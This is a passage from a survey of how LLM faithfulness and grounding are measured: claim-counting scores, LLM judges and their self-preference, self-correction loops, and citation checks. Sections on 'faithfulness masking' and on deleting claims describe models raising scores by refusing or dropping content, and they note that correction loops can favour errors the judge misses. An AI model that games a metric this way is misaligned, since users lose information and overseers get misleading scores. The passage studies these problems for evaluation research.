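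Now suppose the trial report also states that participants took 50 mg of drug X once a day, and that another model gives this answer:

| Claim in the dosage response | Status |
|---|---|
| The trial had 240 adults. | Explicit in the report |
| Stroke occurred in 6% of those who took drug X. | Explicit in the report |
| Stroke occurred in 9% of those who did not. | Explicit in the report |
| Participants took 500 mg at a time. | Contradicted |
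| Participants took the drug three times a day. | Contradicted |

This response also scores 0.6, although a reader who followed it would take 30 times the trial's daily dose. Its three supported claims have better evidence than the original response's, one of which comes only from advertising. Its two failures are more serious than the original's true but unsupported remark about disability, but the score reflects neither difference. The scores differ only if the judge accepts common knowledge as support, which raises the original response to 0.8 and leaves the dosage response at 0.6.

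Min and colleagues say their formula assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, repeats these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they satisfy these conditions reasonably well. The drug example satisfies none of them. People could disagree about whether a press release establishes that a drug "prevents" strokes, a claim about bleeding matters more than the number of participants, and the two documents describe the drug's effect differently.

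### How splitting claims changes the score

The score also depends on how the judge divides the text. The table shows several ways to divide the dosage response without changing its meaning.

| Division of the dosage response | Supported | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, as above | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Merge the dosage claims into "500 mg three times a day" | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Split the first claim into "there was a trial", "the participants were adults" and "there were 240 of them" | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
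| Make both of these changes | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Merge the first claim with a wrong one: "240 adults took 500 mg at a time" | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

Merging two errors into one claim raises the score because they count as a single failure. Splitting a supported claim also raises it because each part counts as supported. Merging a supported claim with a false one lowers the score because the combined claim is false. An instruction to write "one or more statements" for each sentence can reasonably be read to allow all of these divisions, which give scores from 0.50 to 0.83.

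*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested whether splitting a summary into claims helps an evaluator find errors, using four sets of human-annotated summaries. In one procedure, the evaluator checked a whole summary at once. In the other, the language model Llama 3.3 first split the summary into claims, which the evaluator then checked. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

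| Evaluator | Whole summary | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 75.0% | 72.1% |

Splitting summaries into separate claims helped the smaller MiniCheck and Llama models considerably but made the strongest judges slightly worse. A plausible explanation is that small models have trouble checking many facts at once, while large models can do this and lose useful context when they check each claim alone. For the language models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because they used the RAGAS prompt for separate claims and a different prompt for whole summaries. That second prompt also had the judge label each sentence, so even the "whole summary" results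 involve some division of the text.

### FACTS Grounding

The prompt for whole summaries came from FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark of long answers based on documents. It has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. About half of the requests are private so that developers cannot train on them. Each response goes through two checks.

The eligibility check screens out responses that do not address the request, such as the vague answer about third-quarter revenue. In the original version, three judges assessed each response separately, and a response failed only if all three rejected it. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, even if every claim in it is grounded. Jacovi and colleagues report that this check lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

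The same three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked grounding. To choose the judges' prompts, Jacovi and colleagues tested seven templates on about 400 human-labeled responses. One template had the judge assess the whole response and return "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". Another had it label every sentence and give a reason and, where one existed, an excerpt from the document.

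The same instructions can make one judge more accurate and another much too strict. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 95% of the ungrounded responses with the simpler template, but 56% when it labeled sentences. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 94% to 32%, although it also rejected more of the grounded responses, 17% instead of 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 35% of the grounded responses when it labeled sentences, so Jacovi and colleagues gave it a different template.

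Each judge either accepts or rejects a response. A judge's score for a model is the percentage of responses it accepts, and the model's final score is the average across judges, so a response accepted by two of the three judges counts as two thirds of an accepted response. A final score of 60% could mean that the judges all accepted the same 60% of the responses, or that they disagreed about most of them. The disagreements were often large. On the public requests, before the eligibility check, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69.2% of the responses by OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 65.3%, and GPT-4o accepted 50.1%.

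*The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced a second version in December 2025, with the same requests, a slightly modified prompt and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding standings published with it, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, with scores too close to rank given margins of about two points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. These standings predate most of the models in use in late 2026.

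The new judges are better than the old ones at finding ungrounded responses, but they are still unreliable. On 320 responses with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 76% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 72%. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed 79% of the time, because most responses were grounded.

The judges' mistakes also compress the scale. In the published figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the grounded responses and 51% of the ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 accepted 73% and 32%. At those rates, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, below that minimum, so the rates must vary between models. Still, a score of 74% does not mean that 26% of the responses contain an error.

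### Showing the judge annotated examples

FaithJudge, the method proposed in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, with notes by human annotators, before it assesses a summary. The annotators marked the hallucinated passages, identified the relevant parts of the article, and labeled each problem as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Unwanted material is contradicted or unsupported. Benign additions are absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, like the remark about disability in the drug example. Questionable cases are hard to classify.

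The researchers tested this on FaithBench, which has ten annotated summaries of each of 75 articles. The judge received nine of an article's summaries with their annotations and assessed the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without the annotations. Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from the examples and the prompt.

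These figures leave out the benign and questionable cases. When the researchers included them and counted both as hallucinated, FaithJudge scored 77.6% and the ordinary prompt scored 65.2%. FaithJudge also scored about 4 to 10 points higher on summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data from another collection.

The examples probably help by showing the judge which parts of an article other models got wrong and how strictly the annotators interpreted support. As the researchers added examples, the judge got better at finding hallucinations and became only slightly more likely to flag a sound summary. With nine examples, it still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations.

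FaithJudge was much less successful at distinguishing between kinds of problem. When the researchers had it label summaries as consistent, benign or unwanted, it recognised only 10 of the 84 that annotators had labeled benign and called 51 of them consistent. The researchers therefore kept only the yes/no version, which was a reasonable choice given these errors.

The method's main limitation is that people must first annotate several responses to the same source. The method suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but not a company whose users upload new documents every day.

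### Judges that favor their own responses

A judge may also favor its own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that the three judges they used rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is one reason they used several judges. This difference alone cannot establish bias, because a model might write better responses than the others.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these explanations by adding human ratings. They collected responses to 596 prompts from nine language models, which gave 5,364 responses. Three people rated each response on six qualities, including faithfulness, and the nine models then rated the responses as judges. For a single quality, their statistical model is roughly

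J = a + bH + g × own + f × family + error

J is the judge's rating and H is the average human rating. The numbers *a* and *b* differ for each judge, to allow for judges that are more generous than people or less sensitive to quality. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, such as one Claude model judging another. *g* therefore measures how much extra a judge gives its own responses when people rate the quality as equal.

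For example, if *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25, a judge rates its own response of quality 0.5 at 0.65 and an equally good response from an unrelated model at 0.40.

The real effects were smaller than in this example and varied between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses, while two older Claude models showed almost no preference. Llama 3 8B rated its own responses more harshly than others', especially on faithfulness. Mistral Large favored its own responses more on faithfulness than on other qualities. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Most models showed less bias on summaries than on open-ended questions, so results from general chat probably overstate the bias in judging grounding.

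A small bias can still change a ranking. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point to a 0.02 difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, about as large as the bias they measured. Their estimates depend on human ratings, though, and agreement between raters was modest after correction for chance. The main results held when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other model families.

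They suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores, or using judges from several families when no human ratings are available. The current FACTS Grounding judges come from Google and OpenAI, whose models took the top four places in December 2025. Those models may simply be better grounded, and nobody has shown that the newer judges also favor models from their own family. But that bias can't be ruled out without a judge from another developer, such as Anthropic or xAI.

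The quality of the responses can affect a judge in more basic ways. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 responses from four small language models. The LLM judge was one of three methods that gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to incorrect ones, so filtering these responses by its scores would have favored the incorrect ones.

### Refusals that score as faithful

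A model can also avoid every unsupported claim by making no claims. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into long texts based on Balzac's novels and gave four models quizzes of 30 questions. The quizzes separately tested whether a model could find stated facts, draw inferences from them, and avoid inventing information. The third test gave the faithfulness score. Half the quizzes included an instruction to say when the text did not contain the information, followed by "Don't make it up."

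For GPT-5 mini, this instruction raised average faithfulness from 74.1% to 89.8% and lowered the share of stated facts the model found from 96.4% to 90.3%. With the longest texts the model could handle, faithfulness rose from 73% to 90%, but the share of facts found fell from 89% to 72%. In one quiz, where the facts were concentrated near the middle of the text, the model found none of them and drew none of the inferences, but still scored 100% for faithfulness.

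That is a single quiz, but the reason for the score applies to any measure that counts only fabrications. A model that refuses every question makes nothing up, so it gets a perfect score. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking" and recommend always reporting faithfulness alongside the share of facts found.

Evaluators treat refusals in different, defensible ways, and the score alone does not show which one the developer chose. A bare refusal contains no claims about the source, so the RAGAS formula becomes 0/0 and the developer has to choose a value. FActScore leaves refusals out, so ChatGPT's score of 58.3% excludes the 14.2% of biographies it declined to write. Counting each refusal as zero would lower the score to 50.0%. FACTS Grounding can reject a refusal at the eligibility stage, which treats it the same as a fabricated answer.

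### Keeping the verdicts behind the average

Defenders of claim-by-claim evaluation can reply that most of these losses come from the reporting, not from the evaluation. RAGAS produces a list of statements, with an explanation and a verdict for each, before it computes a fraction. The sentence-labeling template in FACTS Grounding produces more detail. For the false claim about bleeding, it would return the sentence, the label "contradictory", a reason and the conflicting line from the trial report. For the remark about disability, it would return the label "unsupported" and no excerpt. A developer who saves this record can show a user what went wrong and later recalculate the score with a different rule.

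This reply is largely right. The original and dosage responses both score 0.6, but anyone who reads the two lists of verdicts can tell them apart. Producing the list can also improve the verdict, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. An average is still the right output for a leaderboard, which compares models over more than a thousand requests, and the developer can publish the records with it. Direct ratings leave no such records to publish, because the judge never separates the claims.

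The records also omit some information. RAGAS checks only whether the passages support a statement, so a "no" can mean either a contradiction or a harmless addition, unless the written explanation makes clear which. The FACTS template can preserve the sentence "Drug X prevents strokes" as an excerpt, but it has no field for recording that the sentence comes from the drug's maker.

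## What happens to the evidence when a model corrects its own answer?

In the simplest self-correction loop, a model writes a draft, the same model or another program criticises it, a model rewrites it, and a rule determines whether the process repeats. The user normally sees only the last version.

A critique of the response about drug X would need to identify the false claim about bleeding, because the score of 0.6 alone would not show which claims to change.

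### What passes from one round to the next

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single language model for every step, with separate prompts for the draft, the feedback and the rewrite. The feedback prompt asks for specific phrases to change and a concrete way to improve them. If *x* is the user's request, y₀ the first draft and f₀ the feedback on it, the model, M, writes each new draft from the whole history:

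yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Specific feedback helps a model correct its answer more than generic feedback does. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for repeated attempts at a task. After each attempt, an evaluator returns a score, which may be just pass or fail. A language model reads the attempt and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt. The program usually stores only one to three reflections, to keep the prompt short. A pass/fail score does not include the cause of a failure, so the reflection is the model's guess at that cause.

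Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the open-ended critique with questions that the model writes to test the facts in its draft. The model answers the questions and uses the answers to write a final version. In the better variants, the prompt for answering leaves out the draft, because models tend to repeat errors already in the prompt. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

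Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification need no information beyond the prompt and the model's parameters. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model use tools, such as a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The model writes its critique with the tool's results in the prompt. For factual questions, those results are extracts of up to 400 characters from the top web page for each search.

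RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) edits finished text from any model. It writes search queries about the text and retrieves web passages. For each passage in turn, it uses one prompt to check whether the passage and the text imply the same answer to the query. If they disagree, it uses another prompt to edit the text as lightly as possible. It then returns the edited text with an "attribution report" of up to five evidence passages.

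The methods also stop for different reasons:

| Method | When it stops | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The feedback contains a stop signal, or the loop reaches its limit (four rounds in the tests) | The last draft |
| Reflexion | The evaluator judges the attempt correct, or the loop reaches a limit on attempts | The last attempt |
| Chain-of-Verification | The model has written one revised answer | The revised answer |
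| CRITIC | The critique accepts the answer, the answer stops changing, or the loop reaches its limit (three rounds for factual questions) | The last answer |
| RARR | The program has considered every retrieved passage | The edited text and the attribution report |

None of these rules guarantees a correct answer. Self-Refine and CRITIC return the last draft in the same form whether the loop ran out of rounds or stopped because the critique found no fault.

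### Correction without outside evidence

Self-Refine worked well on tasks that depend on style or preference. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. But GPT-4's accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model often failed to detect errors, and 94% of ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was "everything looks good".

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that self-correction could make reasoning worse. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of correction and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, but a system in real use doesn't have the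 correct answers to check against.

Those models are now obsolete, but later ones still have trouble finding their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets them. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and GPT-5 scored 29.1%. Over five rounds of revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1.

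When the researchers supplied the unmet requirements as feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The test is generous because the feedback lists the same items that determine the next score. Still, the result indicates that the models could make most corrections once they knew what was missing.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that self-correction worked better on tasks with explicit rules. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction removed an average of about 66% of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on reasoning and expert-knowledge questions.

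An overall accuracy figure can hide how many answers change when a model corrects itself. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.56% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.32% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by just over one point.

Stav and colleagues did not test summarisation. Checking a summary is somewhat like their logic task, because the model can compare each claim with a text in the prompt. But deciding whether "associated with" supports "prevents" takes more judgment than checking a formula, so their best results may not carry over to grounding.

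Chain-of-Verification provides more direct evidence about factual writing. When Dhuliawala and colleagues applied it to biographies by Meta's Llama 65B, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. The model could evidently answer more accurately than it did in its drafts. When asked to list people, it got only about 17% of the items in its drafts right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

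This method cannot help if the model's memory is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm incorrect answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. A check from memory also tests factual accuracy rather than grounding, so it would probably approve the true but unsupported claim that stroke is a leading cause of disability.

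### Correction with outside evidence

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC with and without its search engine on three sets of factual questions. With search, ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer, rose by 7.7 points. It rose by 2.3 points when the model had to generate the evidence itself.

A more recent paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), examined what happens to individual claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared the general medical ones with retrieved guideline passages. It labeled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims for up to three rounds, stopping early if none remained.

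The researchers repeated this with four retrieval methods and three runs of each, for a total of 1,920 answers. Depending on the retrieval method, between 85% and 95% of the loops ended with the verifier refuting no claims, which does not mean that all the claims were correct. The researchers manually reviewed all 606 claims refuted in the first round and found that only 284 were hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong to refute them. The other 87 followed a different source or another edition of the guidelines.

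These false alarms introduced errors, because the rewriting model had to change claims that were already correct. After grouping repeated claims, the researchers counted 75 that the verifier had wrongly refuted, and 15 of them became errors. The verifier still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, and 17 of them (35%) came from the correction step.

Those 49 errors were in only 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. But the 1.7% covers only errors that the verifier flagged. A doctor who had not seen the verifier's verdicts also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong, with a confidence interval of 95 to 963. An estimate of 452 means roughly one undetected error for every four answers. The errors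 were small but potentially important, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

### Deletion as a way to raise the score

A claim-counting score is the fraction of claims that pass, so a model can raise it by deleting failed claims. The table shows this for the response about drug X, with both the trial report and the press release as the source.

| Revision | Grounded claims | Score |
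|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Delete claims 4 and 5 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Delete everything except claim 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| Delete claim 4 and change claim 5 to "The trial was too small to assess bleeding" | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Make the same change to claim 5 but keep claim 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

Deleting claims 4 and 5 produces a perfect score, but the claim that drug X "prevents" strokes still depends on the press release. The response still lacks the warning that the trial was too small to assess bleeding. The last revision in the table includes that warning and a true remark about disability, yet it scores lower than a response containing only the number of participants.

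The formula gives more credit for correcting one of the two failed claims, which raises the score to 4/5, or 0.80, than for deleting it, which gives 3/4, or 0.75. But once both claims have been corrected or deleted, the score is 1.0 either way. Deletion is easier because it requires no replacement fact. Kamelhar (2026) points out in *GSAR*, a proposal for evaluating systems that investigate technical failures, that dropping contradicted claims inflates a score in this way.

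Real corrections also shorten responses. In the biographies that Dhuliawala and colleagues tested, Chain-of-Verification reduced the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the share of facts that Wikipedia supported suggests that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography. By the same estimate, unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, so the shorter biographies are better for most purposes.

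The loss of correct answers was greater for lists of people by profession and birthplace. The method reduced wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced correct names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Some prompts require deletion. The prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) requires the model to correct contradicted claims and remove claims it cannot verify or replace. Under this rule, the model would delete the remark about disability even though it is true. The repair prompt in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) is stricter and allows only facts stated explicitly in the source. If an evaluator wrongly flagged the claim that the stroke rate was a third lower, the model would have to remove it, because neither document contains that calculation.

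Deletion can still be the right choice. A medical service might reasonably prefer a short answer with no unsupported claims to a longer one that a patient cannot check. But giving the rewriting model the evidence can reduce the need for deletion. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026), GPT-5.2 corrected descriptions of aerial photographs. It more often replaced wrong words with accurate ones, instead of removing them, when the prompt included the photograph.

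A correction loop can also weaken a claim without deleting it. In the cardiology experiment, the verifier refuted 18 distinct claims that were correct according to other medical sources. The model weakened 11 of them until the verifier no longer refuted them, which left them safe but less informative.

### What the final answer leaves out

Self-Refine keeps every draft and critique in the prompt while it runs, but returns only the last draft. A reader of the corrected answer about drug X would not know that an earlier draft had denied any bleeding risk, or which line of the trial report contradicted it. Reflexion drops older reflections even while it runs, once its memory is full.

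The discarded history can help a reviewer decide what to check. Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge a sample of the claims the verifier had accepted. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 claims on which the two models disagreed, compared with 2 of the 89 on which they agreed. The sample is small, but it suggests disagreements are worth keeping.

The stopping rule can also hide the kind of problem a response has. Kamelhar criticises loops that choose only between trying again and stopping. In the drug example, the model can fix "prevents" by changing it to "is associated with fewer strokes", but it needs a new source to establish whether the drug causes bleeding. A loop that receives only a pass/fail signal could send both problems back for the same kind of rewrite.

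This criticism applies more to Reflexion than to the other methods. Self-Refine's written feedback can distinguish loose wording from missing evidence, but the method has no step for finding a new source. CRITIC can run another search. Kamelhar's system adds a third action so it can rewrite a report without repeating the investigation behind it.

Repeated checking also selects for errors that the evaluator cannot detect. Suppose a loop used the GPT-5 judge from FACTS Grounding, with its acceptance rates of 73% for grounded responses and 32% for ungrounded ones, and generated new drafts until one passed. If each draft had a 79% chance of being grounded, the share of ungrounded responses among those released would be

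(0.21 × 0.32) / (0.21 × 0.32 + 0.79 × 0.73) ≈ 0.10

The loop would cut the error rate from 21% to about 10%, but every released response would have passed the judge, so the judge's verdicts would imply an error rate of zero. More rounds would not lower the 10%, because the same judge would check each new draft. Revisions aimed at the judge's objections could do better than fresh drafts if they fixed the errors, or worse if they only made the errors harder to detect. Measuring the result therefore requires a different evaluator or a human check.

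### Measuring how much of the draft survives

RARR avoids some of these losses. Its attribution report lets a reader inspect the evidence, and Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the original text each revision preserved. Human annotators first decide whether the revision, *y*, fully preserves the intent of the original, *x*. The intent score, *I*, is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The overall preservation score is

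preservation = I × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Lev(x, y) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn *x* into *y*. An unchanged text scores 1, and a revision that changes the intent scores 0, even if it alters only a few characters.

Gao and colleagues used this measure to compare RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing system, on passages that Google's PaLM model wrote to answer factual questions. Attribution is the percentage of sentences that the evidence fully supports. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, so it is low if either is low.

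| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

EFEC looks better on attribution alone, but it often reduced a passage to one sentence. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. The report came out in 2015. EFEC kept only the creation date, while RARR corrected the year of the report and kept the rest. Both revisions scored 100% for attribution, but EFEC's scored 0% for preservation.

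Gao and colleagues also edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them. They preserved 88% of the original text, so full attribution did not require drastic cuts.

In the drug example, the five claims written as one paragraph contain 161 characters. Deleting claims 4 and 5 removes 76 characters, so preservation could be at most 0.53 even though the groundedness score is 1.0. Publishing both numbers would show readers that the response had lost almost half its text.

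Preservation is still an incomplete check, because it compares the revision with the draft instead of the source. Deleting a false claim lowers the score as much as deleting a true claim of the same length. The measure also cannot detect the missing warning about bleeding, since the draft never contained it.

RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including some hallucinations, and it can make a correct claim wrong. For example, it changed a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* first aired on NBC to say that it first aired on MeTV, because it had retrieved a page about reruns. For drug X, an attribution report could show that "prevents" came from a press release, but the reader would have to decide whether to trust the press release.

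These methods show that a model can correct its answer without the evidence being discarded. A developer can save the drafts, the criticisms and the passages behind each change, and still show most users only the final answer. Masimov and colleagues' system recorded a verdict, a cited passage and a short reason for each claim it checked, and linked every rewrite to the refuted claims that prompted it. The researchers used those records to trace 17 of the remaining errors to the correction step.

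## What is lost about where a claim's support came from?

Records like those Masimov and colleagues kept show which passage an evaluator compared with each claim, but not whether the passage is good evidence or whether the model used it when writing the claim. For "Drug X prevents strokes", a reader might want to know that the words match a sentence in source B, that source B is a press release, and that the model took the claim from there instead of recalling it from training.

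### Checking citations

Many assistants attach citations to their sentences, but someone still has to check that the citations are right. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential way to do this automatically. In ALCE, its benchmark, a model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites up to three of them for each sentence. The passages are 100 words long so that a person can check them quickly.

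ALCE uses TRUE's entailment classifier, written here as φ. It returns 1 if a set of passages implies a sentence and 0 if not. For a sentence *s* with cited passages *C*, citation recall is

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The recall of a response is the average over its sentences. Citation precision looks at each citation, *c*, separately. A citation is irrelevant if it fails to support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

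φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

Precision is the average score over all citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model writes "Drug X prevents strokes" and cites both the trial report and the press release. The press release contains the statement, so recall is 1. The trial report describes only an association, so it does not support the sentence alone, and the press release still supports the sentence without it. ALCE would mark the trial report as irrelevant and give the sentence a precision of 0.5. Deleting the citation to the trial report would raise precision to 1 but leave the reader with only the press release.

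The precision rule also gives no credit for partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024), a later evaluation method, describes a case where one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE counts the second citation as redundant, although a reader could reasonably want it. ALiiCE instead splits sentences into claims before checking citations.

Such choices can greatly change a score. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compared ALCE's rules with a revised version and found that GPT-3.5's citation precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3% under the revised rules. Llama 3 8B moved from sixth place to first among the seven models tested with the same prompting method.

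### Sourcing errors in news assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the best-known study of citations in deployed assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses. Sourcing was the most common cause, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of responses, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The EBU and BBC were particularly concerned about responses that attributed a false claim to a publisher that had not made it. Such an error can mislead the reader and damage the publisher's reputation.

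Gemini accounts for much of the 31% sourcing figure. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its responses, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If all four gave equal numbers of responses, the other three averaged about 17%, so the 31% overstates how often a typical assistant had such an issue.

ASIS International reports that the share of responses to questions about BBC news that had significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results, although newer models had replaced many of those the journalists tested.

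The 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews are more recent but cover a different product. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that a cited page supported 56.7% of cited statements. This measure is similar to ALCE's citation recall but leaves out statements without citations. The estimate also covers only health questions, so it does not show whether news assistants have improved.

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, where they might notice such errors (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

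### Unreliable and conflicting sources

A correct citation can still lead to a bad source. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) described this problem in July. In September, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported similar findings by Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation. If a chatbot accurately repeats a claim from such an outlet and cites the right page, the sentence receives the maximum score for citation recall and precision.

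MiniCheck, RAGAS and FACTS Grounding give a trial report no more weight than a press release. This is reasonable when a company has already selected documents it trusts, but it works less well when a search engine selects the documents.

When sources conflict, an evaluator has to decide which passage to believe. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) faced this problem while building a test set of 661 claims. A program retrieved five passages for each claim, and annotators recorded whether each passage supported, partly supported or refuted the claim, or was irrelevant. When the passages conflicted, the annotators considered how reliable each source was and searched for more information. Wang and colleagues say that how to combine conflicting evidence is still an open question.

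Wang and colleagues' annotators could not decide 222 of the claims, about a third, from the five passages alone. A classifier that keeps only the highest score would still give a verdict on all of them. For "Drug X prevents strokes", an annotator following their procedure would consider who wrote the press release and might look for a larger trial.

### Provenance density

A simple remedy would be to count the sources behind each claim and give reputable ones more weight. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a measure of this kind, which they call provenance density. A program splits an answer into claims and runs a web search for each. It then scores up to three results per claim:

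w = reputation × (match)³

Reputation is 1 for government, university, major news and some other sites, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for the rest. Match is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords that appear in the search result. Cubing the match reduces the weight of partial matches, so a result with half the keywords gets an eighth of the credit for a full match.

The program combines these weights into a density between 0 and 1:

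density = tanh[ ⅕ × Σ (total weight for each claim)^1.2 ]

The tanh function keeps the result below 1 however much evidence there is. If three reputable sites each contain every keyword of a single claim, the density is about 0.63. A second claim with equally good coverage raises it to about 0.90. The model also generates five answers to the same question, and the full score falls if they contradict one another.

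Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on 200 answers by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o labeled 41 of them as hallucinated. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen sound answer scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one; random scoring would give 0.5.

| Measure | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.47 | 0.37–0.57 |
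| Consistency alone | 0.60 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Both combined | 0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |

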